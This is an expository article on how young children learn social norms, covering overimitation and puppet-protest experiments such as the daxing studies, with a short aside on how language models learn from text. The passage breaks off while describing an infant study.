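# How children learn social norms by copying and correcting others, and how this compares with learning norms from text

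## What is a social norm, and how can we tell that a child has learned one?

A social norm is a shared standard for how people in a group ought to act, maintained by how people respond to violations. Examples include standing in line at a grocery store and returning what one has borrowed. Young children learn these standards even though adults rarely spell them out. Psychologists have studied how they do so since at least 1932, when Jean Piaget published his work on children's understanding of the rules of games. Much of the research that followed relied on interviews, which leave out children too young to explain themselves. In newer experiments, researchers observe which actions two- and three-year-olds copy and how they react when somebody else gets an action wrong. Researchers have recently begun to ask a related question about language models, whose evidence about norms comes from written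 text.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008), an adult showed German three-year-olds a made-up game called "daxing", which meant pushing a building block across a Styrofoam board with a wooden bat until it fell into a gutter. The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter by itself, and marked that as a mistake. Then Max, a hand puppet controlled by a second experimenter, announced that he was going to dax and tipped the board. Children often objected, some with words such as "No! It does not go like this!" They rarely objected when Max did the same thing after saying only that he wanted to show them something.

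The child who objected may have noticed only that adults push the block with the bat. In that case, she knew a regularity, which is a pattern in what people do, whether or not anyone thinks they ought to do it. For example, if a neighbour walks her dog at seven every morning and one day doesn't appear, people on the street are surprised, but nobody tells her off.

Daxing is also a convention, a shared way of doing something that could have been different. The adult might have taught tipping as the game and pushing as the mistake. But people can share a convention without thinking that anyone ought to follow it. Rakoczy and Schmidt, in *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms*, give clothing as an example of a convention that need not be normative. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, count wearing a tie at the office as a norm. Both can be right, because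 the tie may be a habit in one firm, while in another a man without one is criticised. The tie becomes a social norm when people hold that one ought to wear it and respond to those who do not. Such a response is a sanction, which can be anything that marks an act as wrong, from a frown to exclusion or a fine. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, likewise look for shared behaviour where conforming affects how others judge a person.

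The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm more exactly, in terms of beliefs and preferences, and Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) simplify her definition in *Young children's protest*. A norm governs a behaviour in a population when most members know that a rule exists for that type of situation, prefer to follow it if they believe most others follow it, and prefer to follow it if they believe most others expect them to. The belief that others follow the rule is an empirical expectation, and the belief that others expect one to follow it is a normative expectation. A convention needs only empirical expectations, and it becomes a norm when people also hold normative ones. This is a demanding standard for a three-year-old, who would need beliefs about what other people expect of one another. Brandl and colleagues grant that a simpler understanding might be enough, and they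 doubt that any definition could settle the matter because they see no neutral way to defend one.

### What makes an expectation normative

Suppose someone expects a bus at nine and no bus comes. Her expectation was wrong, so she revises it. If she expects a friend to return an umbrella and the friend keeps it, the friend is at fault and she has no reason to revise her expectation. Schmidt and Rakoczy, in *Developing an understanding of normativity*, describe this as a difference in direction of fit. A descriptive expectation has to fit the world, whereas people's conduct has to fit a normative expectation. Criticism is therefore appropriate when someone breaks a norm, while a broken regularity calls only for surprise.

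Schmidt and Rakoczy list four features of norms, and Max's mistake illustrates them all. A norm sets a standard of correctness, so the child can judge whether Max is playing as he should. It is general, applying to any player, puppet or child, whatever that player happens to like. It also has force. People who feel bound by a norm could break it but think they should not, whereas gravity leaves the block no choice and a gunman compels obedience without any right to it. Finally, a norm holds within a context. Picking up the ball is an offence in soccer but ordinary play in handball. A norm can still be general in this sense, since it applies to everyone in a certain kind of situation. When Max said he only wanted to show the child something, he was outside the game, so its rules did not apply to him.

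Because of these features, researchers pay close attention to children's wording. "I don't want you to" expresses one child's wish, while "It doesn't go like that" appeals to a standard for everyone and doesn't mention the speaker. Psychologists call the second, impersonal kind of wording generic normative language. Rakoczy and colleagues scored it separately from plain commands such as "Take the stick!", which a child might give because she prefers the stick.

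### Game rules and moral rules

Before the adult introduced daxing, there was no correct or incorrect way to dax. The philosopher John Searle calls rules of this sort constitutive, meaning that they make a game the game it is. His formula for them is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain piece of wood counts as a queen in chess, and pushing the block with the bat counts as daxing in Max's game. Regulative rules, by contrast, guide activities that could in principle go on without them (Brinck, 2014). People would still eat if there were no table manners. A stick can knock down a banana because it is long and stiff, but a chess queen has its powers only because the players accept that it does. Rakoczy and colleagues concede that real games mix the two. In pool, on which they modelled the version of daxing with the board and bat, the cue is also a physical tool for getting the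 ball into the hole.

Made-up constitutive rules are useful in experiments because no child can have learned them at home, but they make a child's objection ambiguous. A driver who runs a red light is still driving, whereas someone who tips the board is arguably not daxing at all. The objecting child might therefore mean that anyone who daxes must use the bat, or that "daxing" means using the bat. Brandl and colleagues raise this second, non-normative reading and leave it open. They also report Brinck's argument that normative force comes from whoever lays down the policy, so a constitutive rule has such force only indirectly. They reply that children do seem ready to enforce the rule, sometimes by physically stopping the puppet.

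Some rules are less arbitrary than those of daxing. The psychologist Elliot Turiel distinguished moral rules, which concern welfare, justice and rights, from conventional rules, which coordinate a group and could have been different. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on moral development, he and colleagues such as Melanie Killen, Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana asked children about imagined transgressions, such as hitting another child or breaking a classroom rule. From the age of three or four, children judged moral transgressions to be more serious than conventional ones, more deserving of punishment, and less dependent on the setting or on what an authority says. This work challenged the view, held by Piaget and later Lawrence Kohlberg, that young children pass through a stage in which they confuse morality with convention.

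Researchers disagree about how deep the difference between moral and conventional norms goes. Turiel's school treats the two as separate domains of thought. Jensen and colleagues contrast this with a proposal that strong feeling makes the difference. Disgusting acts that harm nobody can test the two views. If people condemn such an act as firmly as they condemn hitting, and are as unwilling to let an authority permit it, then harm is not what sets the strict rules apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* is mostly about debates over whether the distinction exists, what its nature is and why it matters.

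### Four ways to look for a norm in a child

Faithful copying is the oldest evidence that a child has learned a norm, and the easiest to collect. It includes overimitation, in which a child copies steps that visibly do nothing to achieve the goal of a demonstration. Copying can show that a child has taken in an action in detail and finds it worth repeating, but it cannot show that she thinks anyone ought to perform it. She may conform to a norm because she likes the action or fears a scolding. Even if she expects others to do the same, that is not enough to show she has learned a norm. Rakoczy and colleagues discuss earlier work in which two-year-olds who had seen a new tool used for one purpose kept to that purpose and expected others to do so too. Those children might have understood what the tool is for, or they might have tracked how people usually use it.

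Protest, a child's spontaneous objection or correction when someone breaks a rule, was meant to close this gap. It can show that a child applies a standard to someone else even when she has lost nothing herself, which makes it a form of third-party enforcement. But protest alone doesn't show why she objects. Brandl and colleagues propose three other reasons children might have objected to Max: he disobeyed the adult in charge, he seemed unable to play and needed help, or he said he would do one thing and did another.

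To isolate the rule from any mismatch between words and deeds, Brandl and colleagues acted out a small street scene for 37 children between three and five, nearly all of whom answered questions about traffic lights correctly. When a toy figure crossed at red, only five children commented, and only one of them used normative words. When a figure said it would cross the road but crossed the yard instead, which broke no traffic rule, 15 spoke up. The story format did not explain the silence, since 15 of 32 children objected in normative terms when the researchers acted out daxing with miniature puppets. These results weaken protest as a measure, because children who clearly know a norm may let a violation pass, and children may protest when nobody has broken the rule in question. However, Brandl and colleagues point out that other studies drew protest without any mismatch between words and deeds,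 and they conclude that protest can support a claim of normative understanding but not prove it.

*Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers an even more sceptical reading, in which the child protests because the puppet's unexpected move is unpleasant and experience has taught the child that "pushy words" such as "No!" and "must" change what others do. The paper suggests testing this by making the puppet's right and wrong actions equally familiar to the child beforehand. Temperament also makes protest a less reliable measure. In the daxing study, children who readily corrected Max during an easy warm-up also protested more in the game itself (a correlation of 0.46, or 0.32 after adjusting for age), so a quiet child may be shy rather than unaware of the norm.

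Interviews can show how a child sorts rules and what reasons she gives, but they cannot show that she cares when someone breaks a rule, and they do not work with toddlers. The answers also depend on how hard the question is. Rakoczy and colleagues cite evidence that five-year-olds know that a person could break the rule against bathing in clothes but could not break the physical law that keeps humans from flying. Yet Paulus and Schmidt, in *The early development of the normative mind*, describe a 2017 study in which preschoolers judged physically unlikely events to be immoral and immoral acts to be impossible. Younger children also tend to fail questions like Piaget's, such as whether cows could have been called horses. This may be because they have trouble imagining a different history, and Rakoczy and colleagues suggest that children may understand that a rule is binding before they understand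 that it is arbitrary.

In costly punishment, a child gives something up to penalise a wrongdoer. This can show that she cares enough about a standard to make a sacrifice for it, which a spoken complaint does not show. But she may also punish out of anger or because she dislikes getting less, so costly punishment alone is not enough to show that she is attached to a norm. Jensen and colleagues describe a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other may refuse, leaving both with nothing. Five-year-olds refuse unfair offers, but the child who refuses is also the one who would have received less. A cleaner test is whether she will give something up to penalise unfairness toward someone else.

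### Learning from text

A language model learns under different conditions. In pretraining, the first stage, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection, and its errors lead to small changes in its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. In post-training, its developers adjust the parameters further, using examples of good answers, ratings of the model's own answers, or tasks whose results a program can check. The finished model can also adapt to information in its current input, such as the description of an unfamiliar game, without changing its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. A child at the Styrofoam board learns by watching a player, taking a turn and seeing how other people react to a mistake. How much of this can a model learn from text alone, and could it work out an unfamiliar norm from what others do and which acts they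 sanction?

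## Why do children copy actions that do nothing?

A child who sees an adult tap a box with a stick before opening it will often tap the box too, even when the tapping visibly does nothing. She may think that this is how people ought to open the box, in which case this copying, called overimitation, is an early sign that she is learning norms. But it is also possible that she thinks the tapping helps, wants to please the adult, or copies first and works out the reason later. She would tap the box in each case, so researchers have had to look for situations in which these reasons lead to different behaviour.

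### The puzzle box

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, asked whether learners copy a demonstration less closely when they can see which parts of it matter. They built two puzzle boxes that were identical except that one was clear and the other opaque. Each had a hole in the top, behind a bolt, and a hole in the front, behind a small door. The reward lay in a tube that started at the front hole, and a barrier under the top hole kept any tool inserted there from reaching it. Learners could see the tool hit the barrier only in the clear box. The tube was black in both boxes, so nobody could find the reward just by looking.

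An adult tapped the bolt three times, removed it and pushed a metal rod into the top hole, where it struck the barrier. Then she opened the front door, put the rod into the front hole and pulled out the reward. Only the actions at the front helped get the reward. Each learner watched three demonstrations before trying the box, and one more before each of two further tries. Each learner then repeated the procedure with the other box. Half of the learners began with the opaque box and half with the clear one, so the researchers could separate the effect of seeing inside from the effect of practice.

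Horner and Whiten tested 12 wild-born chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda, and 16 children aged three and four from two Scottish nurseries. They measured copying as the share of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole. The medians were as follows.

| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees who began with the opaque box | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees who began with the clear box | 8% | 0% |
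| Children who began with the opaque box | 71% | 80% |
| Children who began with the clear box | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees who began with the opaque box copied the useless steps but dropped them once they could see inside. Those who began with the clear box mostly kept ignoring the top hole when they moved to the opaque one, apparently because they had learned how the box worked. In two further tests, the same animals chose between two rakes. They usually picked a rake that would touch the food over one that would miss it (a median of 80% correct, compared with 50% for guessing), and a rake with a clear path over one that a transparent panel blocked (75%). They therefore knew enough to see why the top hole was useless.

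Seeing inside the box made no reliable difference to the children's copying. Unlike the chimpanzees, they kept the steps that visibly achieved nothing. They also copied the manner of each action, pushing the bolt out if the adult had pushed it and dragging it out if she had dragged it. The chimpanzees likewise tended to open the front door in the way they had seen.

During a pilot study, children told the experimenter that the game was about copying and were eager to show her how well they could do it. So in the main experiment, she told each child to do whatever was necessary to get the sticker out, said she would not be able to see, and left the room while a hidden camera recorded. The children copied anyway, and they typically put the bolt and door back before calling her in, which removed the evidence of what they had done.

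With only 16 children, the experiment could not detect small effects. The comparison between species was also uneven, because both watched a human demonstrator. But a later study with bonobos found a similar difference. Clay and Tennie (2018), in *Is Overimitation a Uniquely Human Phenomenon*, showed visibly useless actions to 77 children aged three to five and to 46 bonobos. The children readily copied the actions, but none of the bonobos did. According to Science News' *When kids imitate others, they’re just being human*, the experimenters used boxes that could not be opened, partly because they thought frustration might lead to copying. One bonobo watched the experimenter trace a pattern over the box, then skipped the gestures and tried to pry it open.

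*Over-imitation*, a review by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues that tabulates 54 studies, does not count copying with the opaque box as overimitation, because a learner who cannot see the mechanism has good reason to copy every action. Chimpanzees also copied every action with the opaque box. The puzzle is why children still do so with the clear box, when they can see the mechanism.

Being in a laboratory may make children copy useless actions more often, but people also copy them elsewhere. Hoehl and colleagues point out that a child who knows she is taking part in something special may copy every detail to prove that she was paying attention, or may assume that an unfamiliar toy comes with rules. *Social Learning in the Real-World* describes a test of people who did not know that they were in an experiment. Of 100 who saw someone perform a sequence of useless actions, 84 repeated at least part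 of it, compared with 18 of 121 who had seen no demonstration. Children from the age of four copied about as much as adults.

### Trying to stop the copying

In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), who named the behaviour, suspected that it had a deeper cause than politeness or habit. If children copy to play along with an adult, they should stop when they have a strong reason not to.

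They began by training 63 children between three and five. An adult took toy dinosaurs out of eight familiar transparent containers while the children watched. For example, he tapped the side of a plastic jar with a feather and then unscrewed the lid. He asked which of the two actions he "had to do", praised children who recognised that the feather was unnecessary, and corrected the others. Then he brought in an unfamiliar transparent object with a toy turtle inside, and took the turtle out using one useless action and one useful one. He told the child that she could get it out however she wanted, and left the room.

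The training did not stop the children from copying. Another 62 children received the same training but had to find the turtles without watching the adult, and few of them touched the useless parts. Compared with these children, those who saw a demonstration had 147 times higher odds of operating the useless part on one object, 22 times higher on another and five times higher on the third. Children who did best in the training copied as much as those who struggled with it.

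Next, the researchers told each child that the study was over and gave her a prize. An assistant brought the objects back into the room, supposedly for the next participant. The experimenter pretended to worry that the assistant had forgotten to put the turtles inside, and asked the child to check while he hurried to get ready. The child now had good reason to skip the useless step. For two of the three objects, children performed it about as often as before. For the third, the rate fell but was still four times the rate among children who had never seen the demonstration.

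In another experiment, the adult warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra, just like the feather", and told them to do only what they had to do. These children copied the unnecessary actions about as often as children who had received no warning.

Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object to be causally necessary. In most situations this would serve a child well, because she lives among devices whose workings she cannot see, and an adult who flips a switch before turning a handle usually has a reason. But she also comes to believe that useless steps matter, and a warning comes too late to prevent this.

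If children copy useless actions because of their ideas about causes, they should not copy a step that could not possibly be a cause. To test this, the researchers made an object with two halves that a removable piece could join. The adult performed the useless action on one half and took the turtle from the other. Children copied the useless action much more often when the halves were joined than when there was a gap between them. With the gap, they performed it no more often than children who had not watched the adult. Three-month-old infants already react with surprise when one object seems to move another without touching it, so preschoolers should understand what a gap means. But the result came from only 29 children and barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.04).

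The children did not copy everything, either. One object had a basket that the adult turned by an awkward handle near its centre. Of the children who also turned the basket, 78% used an easier grip. Lyons and colleagues took this as a sign that children care about efficiency and would therefore leave out the useless step if they knew it was useless.

These results could also mean that children copy because they think a new object has a proper procedure. The adult defined "have to" in a causal sense, by pointing out that the dinosaur would not come out unless he removed the lid. But children also hear the phrase applied to rules, as when they have to wash their hands before dinner. A child could correctly answer in training that the feather did nothing to the jar, then still copy unnecessary actions on a strange new object because she thinks that is how it should be used. The experiments show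 that it is hard to stop children from copying, but they do not establish what children believe while they do it.

### Four explanations

Lyons and colleagues propose that a child copies a useless step because she mistakes it for a cause of the result. If so, she should copy it even when someone warns her not to, but stop once she sees the reward come out without it. She should also have no reason to object when another person skips the step and succeeds.

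A child might also copy a step without believing anything about it. People's deliberate actions usually have a purpose, so a learner can save effort by copying the whole sequence and dropping the unnecessary parts later. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, call this view "copy first–refine second". It predicts that children copy almost anyone at first and copy less once they know a shorter way. Like the idea that children mistake the step for a cause, it gives the child no reason to object when others leave the step out.

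On a third view, the child copies because she wants to get along with the demonstrator or be like them. She knows the step is useless but performs it anyway, as a guest might join in a toast without wanting the drink. Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter argue that children's copying follows their goals, so a child who mainly wants the reward drops the useless steps and one who mainly wants the relationship keeps them. Copying should then depend on who demonstrates and who is watching. *Why do children overimitate* (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2013) lists some evidence for this. Children are more likely to copy a demonstrator who responds to them, and they copy fewer useless steps when the person who demonstrated them is absent. Children who have already found an efficient method will also switch to a longer one after someone demonstrates it. But wanting the demonstrator to like her gives a child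 no reason to care whether somebody else performs the step.

Keupp and colleagues favour a fourth explanation, that the child thinks the unnecessary step is part of how the activity is done, like the bat in Max's game, which players had to use even though tipping the board also moved the block. The child may know that tapping the box has no effect on the reward and still think that tapping belongs to the game. If so, she should object when someone else leaves the step out, even if that person gets the reward, and object more when the adult has presented the sequence as an established activity. Each of the four explanations can be true of some children or occasions, so the experiments mostly test which one accounts for a particular case.

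### What children expect of other people

Ben Kenward and two colleagues argued in 2011 that norm learning explains overimitation, the copying of unnecessary actions, better than distorted beliefs about causes do. In 2012 he found that preschoolers who copied an unnecessary action also criticised a third party for omitting it. This criticism would not be expected if the children were mistaken about what the action did or wanted to please the person who demonstrated it. Keupp and colleagues then varied how an adult presented a sequence of actions, and measured copying, protest and explicit judgments in the same children.

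Researchers tested 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds on three games. Each game had a main apparatus and another object that was not connected to it. In one game, an adult turned a clock hand on a detached box, then lifted some barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell. Turning the clock hand did not help ring the bell.

For one group, the adult first showed the child how the bell could ring. She then said she would show the child something else, announced "now I'm going to dax", and performed the whole sequence. For the other group, she said she was going to ring the bells and performed the same sequence. The made-up name and the earlier look at the bell suggested that the sequence was an activity in its own right, while the plain description presented it as a way to make a sound.

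The child had a turn while the adult looked away. Then a puppet played twice, once with the useless action and once without it, and the bell rang both times. After each turn the adult asked whether the puppet had played correctly. Finally, the child had another turn, having now seen that the bell rang without the clock hand.

Every child copied the useless action in at least one game on the first turn, and all but one did so on the second. Children copied it less often after watching the puppet, but the rate remained high. A child who had copied the action only because they thought it was necessary should have learned by then that it wasn't. Children also protested in 29% of the trials in which the puppet left the action out, and about half of them did so at least once. They hardly ever protested when the puppet included it. In 84% of the clear protests they used normative words, such as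 "you must do it like this". Some protests came after the bell had rung, when the child could see that the puppet had succeeded.

Children also protested more when the adult had called the game daxing than when she had called it ringing the bells. The five-year-olds tended to say the puppet was wrong when it left the action out and right when it included it. They did so more often than chance in both groups, and more often in the daxing group. The three-year-olds' answers were no better than guesses, perhaps because the question was too hard for them. Other studies have found that three-year-olds protest selectively in play before they can make the same distinction in words.

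How the adult described the game changed how much children protested, but it did not reliably change how much they copied. This is awkward for the normative explanation. If children copied only because they took the action to be obligatory, they should have copied less when the adult said she was just ringing the bells. Keupp and colleagues suggest that the children who heard this description may have seen the action as the adult's own way of doing things. A football fan can copy a player's dance after a goal without thinking that everyone who scores must dance. The suggestion is reasonable, but it means that a child can copy a useless action without regarding it as a norm.

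Some of the extra protest in the daxing group could also come from the mismatch that worried Brandl and colleagues, between what the puppet said and what it did. A puppet that promised to dax and then left out the clock hand may have seemed to break its word. This cannot explain all the protest, because some children objected to the puppet that rang the bells exactly as it had promised.

Defenders of the other explanations could adjust them. They could suppose that a child believes the clock hand has some hidden effect, as people expect a ritual to please a god, or that she thinks everybody ought to resemble the adult. Keupp and colleagues reject the hidden effect as far-fetched for games like these and call the extra premise about resembling the adult ad hoc. A child who thinks everybody ought to resemble the adult also already holds something very close to a norm.

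### A kind model and a cruel one

If children copy to be liked, they should be reluctant to copy someone who has just behaved badly. Schleihauf and Hoehl tested 89 German children, most of them five years old. Each child coloured pictures with three adults. One adult grabbed another's picture, tore it up and threw it in the bin. The third comforted the victim and gave her a new picture. The victim then left for the rest of the session.

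The two remaining adults each showed the child how to get a golden marble out of a transparent box. The adult who had torn the picture went first for 33 children, and the one who had helped went first for 28. The first adult clapped, pushed a lever on top of the box back and forth, tapped a rod three times into her palm, pressed a button on the side of the box, and then lifted out a marble with the rod's magnetic tip. Both adults left the room while the child took a turn. The second adult then showed the child that the rod alone was enough, and the child took another turn alone. A comparison group of 28 children received the box with no demonstration.

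After the long demonstration, children who had watched the cruel adult performed an average of 1.6 of the four useless actions, and those who had watched the kind adult performed 2.1. Children who had seen no demonstration averaged 0.6, mostly because half of them pushed the lever anyway. Once the children who had watched an adult knew the short way, their averages fell to 1.0 and 1.2. The researchers found no reliable difference between the cruel-adult and kind-adult groups on either turn.

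Schleihauf and Hoehl predicted that the adult's character would make no difference at first but would matter once children had learned the short way. The evidence for this is weak. On the second turn, children who had seen the kind adult use the long method still performed significantly more useless actions than the comparison group, while children who had seen the cruel adult use it did not. But this does not show that the two groups differed from each other, and the direct test found no significant evidence that the drop in useless actions depended on which adult the children had seen (p = 0.51). Schleihauf and Hoehl acknowledge this.

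The finding that children copied both models equally at first is also uncertain. On average, they copied the kind adult somewhat more, and more than half tapped the rod into their palm after she had done it, compared with about a quarter after the cruel adult had. With around 30 children in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest preference. Still, even when children were alone in a room, they copied at well above the comparison rate from someone who had just torn up another person's picture, so liking the model does not seem necessary for copying.

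Other experiments reviewed by Schleihauf and Hoehl also found that a model's kindness had little effect. In one, children aged four to eight saw two equally inefficient methods and stuck with their own group's method, whether or not members of that group had behaved badly before. Group loyalty may therefore matter more than the model's conduct, at least when children can choose between two methods. However, in an earlier study with the same marble box, assigning children to groups arbitrarily made no difference to whether they kept the useless actions, so loyalty may depend on more than a group label.

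The kind of action made a much larger difference than the kind of model. Children copied the lever and the button, which were on the box, with an estimated probability of 56%, and the clapping and tapping, which did not touch it, with a probability of 10%. This agrees with what Lyons and colleagues found when there was a gap between the two halves of their object. It is harder to reconcile with Keupp and colleagues' study, in which almost all the children copied useless actions on detached objects. The difference could be that their adult named the activity or its outcome, stayed in the room while the children played, and demonstrated on toys that invited a game, whereas with the marble box, both adults left and the marbles were worth stickers. Children will push a button on the box without a social reason, but they seem to need one to copy a detached action.

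### When children leave the useless step out

Children are selective about what they copy, even in the second year of life. When an adult switches on a lamp with her head because her hands are full, 14-month-olds tend not to copy the odd method, since they can see why she used it. In an earlier study that Horner and Whiten discuss, three-year-olds also left out an irrelevant action when the demonstrator followed it with "Oops". A child learns nothing from a slip about how the activity is done, but an adult who repeats the same steps three times, as the demonstrator did in Horner and Whiten's own study, seems to mean them.

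Children are also more likely to copy a useless step that looks as if it could work. In *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, children copied more when the adult used the same tool for the useless step and the useful one than when she used two different tools. They may have assumed that a tool that worked during the useful step was also doing something during the useless step. But the useless step also looked more like the useful one when the tool was the same, so the resemblance between the actions could explain the result instead.

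Children also copy more in front of people who press them to conform than in private. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, showed 94 children aged five to eight how to handle familiar objects that were unlikely to confuse them about cause and effect. The children copied many useless actions, and older children copied more than younger ones. The older children also copied more from a live adult than from a video, and more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact. The eye contact result would be surprising if children copied mainly in response to friendly attention.

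In 2016, Keupp and colleagues tested whether children would copy a useless action even when it destroyed a valuable object that belonged to someone else. Children often copied the action when it did no damage, but did so significantly less when it destroyed the object. They copied the destructive action more often when the adult had presented the sequence as a conventional activity than when she had presented it as a way of getting a result. They also criticised other people less for leaving the action out when it would have caused damage.

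These results are hard to explain if children copy automatically. They suggest that children weigh the supposed rule against the harm of following it, and make the same allowance for others. The criticism is especially informative, because a child who thought the damage merely excused her from the step might still have insisted that someone else do it. Children will also accept some loss to themselves in order to copy. They have followed a model's redundant steps even though this meant giving up a larger reward, but in that case they did no worse than children who worked by trial and error, so they lost little by copying.

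### Why one explanation may not be enough

Children under two often leave out useless steps, and copying them becomes more common during the preschool years. According to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, adults reproduce irrelevant tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do. This trend is a problem for the idea that overimitation is a causal mistake. If it were, people should copy less as they came to understand mechanisms better, although a person may still drop useless steps within a single task after seeing a shorter method. As people get older, they learn how many activities have a proper form that serves no practical purpose, such as clinking glasses before drinking.

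For preschoolers playing a game, the normative explanation has the best support. It is the only one of the four that predicts protest after the puppet has succeeded, and it explains why children protest more when the game has a name. It also fits how they adjust when following the supposed rule would do damage. The wish to get along with others helps explain why an audience matters, but not why children protest or why they copy someone they have little reason to like.

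However, the normative explanation does not fully account for what children do in the first few moments after a demonstration. It does not explain why they copy pressing a button on the box much more readily than clapping, since either could be part of a ritual. Nor does it explain why children who have just learned to spot silly actions, and are in a hurry to help, still operate a useless lever. Something like the automatic copying that Lyons and colleagues described seems to be involved in these cases, whether or not the child forms a false belief about the lever.

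Schleihauf and Hoehl therefore propose two processes. One is fast and takes little effort. When an adult does something to the reward container that resembles an ordinary useful action, such as pressing a button, the child copies it without asking what it is for. The other is slower and more deliberate. It begins when the child notices that the action may be unnecessary, for instance because it did not touch the container or because someone else got the reward without it. She then decides whether there is another reason to perform it. She copies it if she thinks it is part of a rule or ritual, or if she wants to be like the person who showed it to her, and leaves it out if she only wants the reward.

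This account reconciles results that seemed to conflict. Warnings did not stop the copying in the experiments by Lyons and colleagues because the children were watching an adult operate plausible-looking parts of an unfamiliar object. Copying in the marble task fell sharply after the short demonstration because the children then had a reason to think about the extra steps. Children in the study by Keupp and colleagues saw that turning the clock hand was unnecessary but kept doing it because many of them, on reflection, thought it was part of the game.

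The account is still easier to fit to old results than to confirm with new ones. Its most distinctive prediction in the marble experiment, that a model's character matters only after reflection, received little support. It also needs an independent way to tell which process is operating. If researchers infer fast copying because a child copied a cruel adult, they cannot then use fast copying to explain why the child did so.

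Protest may offer a way to do this, but the timing matters. In the study by Keupp and colleagues, a child could protest only after she had played the game and then watched the puppet play it differently. Seeing a different method is supposed to make her stop and think. She may have regarded the clock hand as obligatory from the start, or she may have copied it without thinking and decided it was a rule only when the puppet left it out.

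## When do children start to correct people who break a rule?

The daxing study by Rakoczy and colleagues introduced the test in which a child watches a puppet play a game wrongly. The researchers needed a situation in which two- and three-year-olds would object without being asked, and that would show whether a child was objecting to a mistake or simply disliked what the puppet did.

### One act, two conditions

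The researchers tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. Each child first watched Max make mistakes in three ordinary tasks, for instance by forgetting something he needed, so that she got used to him and to the idea that she could step in. She then did four tasks with new objects. While Max was away, an adult showed her two things to do with the objects and gave her a turn.

In two of the tasks, the adult named one action and treated the other as a mistake. For example, she called pushing "daxing" and treated tipping as a mistake. In the two control tasks, she presented both actions as equally good and named neither. Max then came back and said either that he would dax or only that he would show the child something. In both cases he tipped the board twice, taking about 15 seconds each time.

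Max therefore made the same movements in both conditions. A child who found tipping strange, or who liked the bat better, had equal reason to object in both. Only a child who thought tipping was a mistake in a particular game had reason to object when Max said he was daxing but not when he didn't. Since every child went through both conditions, a difference between the conditions could not come from having bolder children in one group.

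An observer coded each task from the videotapes by the strongest response the child made before, during or after Max's two attempts. Normative protest, in which the child said how the game ought to go, ranked above a plain command. A single command may only express the child's own preference, but if children give more commands when an act is a mistake than when the same act is not, preference cannot be the whole explanation.

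Three-year-olds used normative words significantly more often when tipping was a mistake, but two-year-olds showed no reliable difference. Brandl and colleagues put the three-year-olds' average score for normative protest between 0.8 and 1 out of 2, so roughly every other mistake drew such an objection. Counting commands as well, the researchers found more protest when tipping was a mistake and no reliable difference between the age groups.

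In this version, the children in the control condition never learned a rule, so they had nothing to enforce. Rakoczy and colleagues fixed this with a second game, also called daxing, which they taught to 24 three-year-olds in both conditions. The adult and the child first built with blocks in the ordinary way. Then the adult brought out a Styrofoam wall with holes of different sizes. One block, half red and half blue, served as a die, and a player could put a block into its hole only when blue came up. After they had played for a while, Max said either that he would dax too, or that he would not dax and would rather build. In both conditions, he then started building with the blocks.

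Now the only difference between the conditions was what Max had announced, and the three-year-olds still protested far more when he had said he was joining the game than when he had opted out. Two-year-olds played a simpler version without the die. They made too few normative protests to analyse, but they also protested more often when Max had said he would dax.

### A rule that nobody had stated

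In both games the adult had told the children how daxing went, so a child who corrected Max might only have been repeating what the adult had said. In *Taking Fiction Seriously*, Rakoczy tested whether children would correct Max without being told the rule. The adult set up a pretend meal with clothespins and a toy frying pan. She called one clothespin a knife and the others carrots, pretended to peel and fry the carrots, and then pretended to eat them with the child. She never said that one must not eat the knife. Max then came back, asked to join in, said he was going to eat something too, and chewed on either a carrot or the knife.

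Three-year-olds protested in 50% of the trials in which Max got the pretence wrong, compared with 8% of those in which he got it right. For two-year-olds the figures were 21% and 0%. Of the 24 children in each age group, 17 three-year-olds and 8 two-year-olds objected at least once. Even the few protests when Max was right made sense within the pretence. For example, one child insisted that he had to cook the carrot first. The adult had only settled what each clothespin stood for, and the children worked out for themselves what this allowed Max to do.

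Rakoczy warns against reading too much into the gap between two- and three-year-olds. As in the daxing study, a silent child may only have been shy. Three-year-olds were also livelier in general. When Max ate a carrot as he should, they added more pretend moves and comments of their own than the two-year-olds did. Some of the age difference may therefore come from three-year-olds being readier to speak up.

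### Before the second birthday

Eighteen-month-olds have few words to protest with, but they can point, hand over an object or pull one away. In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2019), an adult taught infants a simple, game-like action, presenting it to some as how "we" do it and to others as a personal preference. A puppet then played with the infant and did something else. Infants intervened, corrected and directed the puppet more after the "we" version.

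Both groups had learned the same action, so the infants were not just putting things back the way they knew them. They apparently distinguished a shared way of doing something from one person's preference. Schmidt and colleagues think the infant expects her partner to keep to what they do together ("You should do X!") and begins to speak for a whole group only around her third birthday. A simpler possibility is that presenting an action as "ours" also makes it more fun to share. An infant who enjoyed it would then have a reason to steer the puppet back to it, whether or not she thought the puppet was doing anything wrong.

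Younger infants do not correct anybody, so Köster and Hepach showed animated stories to 11-month-olds and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise and mental effort. In one story, a character knocks two balls together, a second character does the same, and the first greets it happily. A third character then either knocks the balls together or throws them in the air, and approaches the pair. The pair either welcome it with a happy sound or make an angry sound and turn away.

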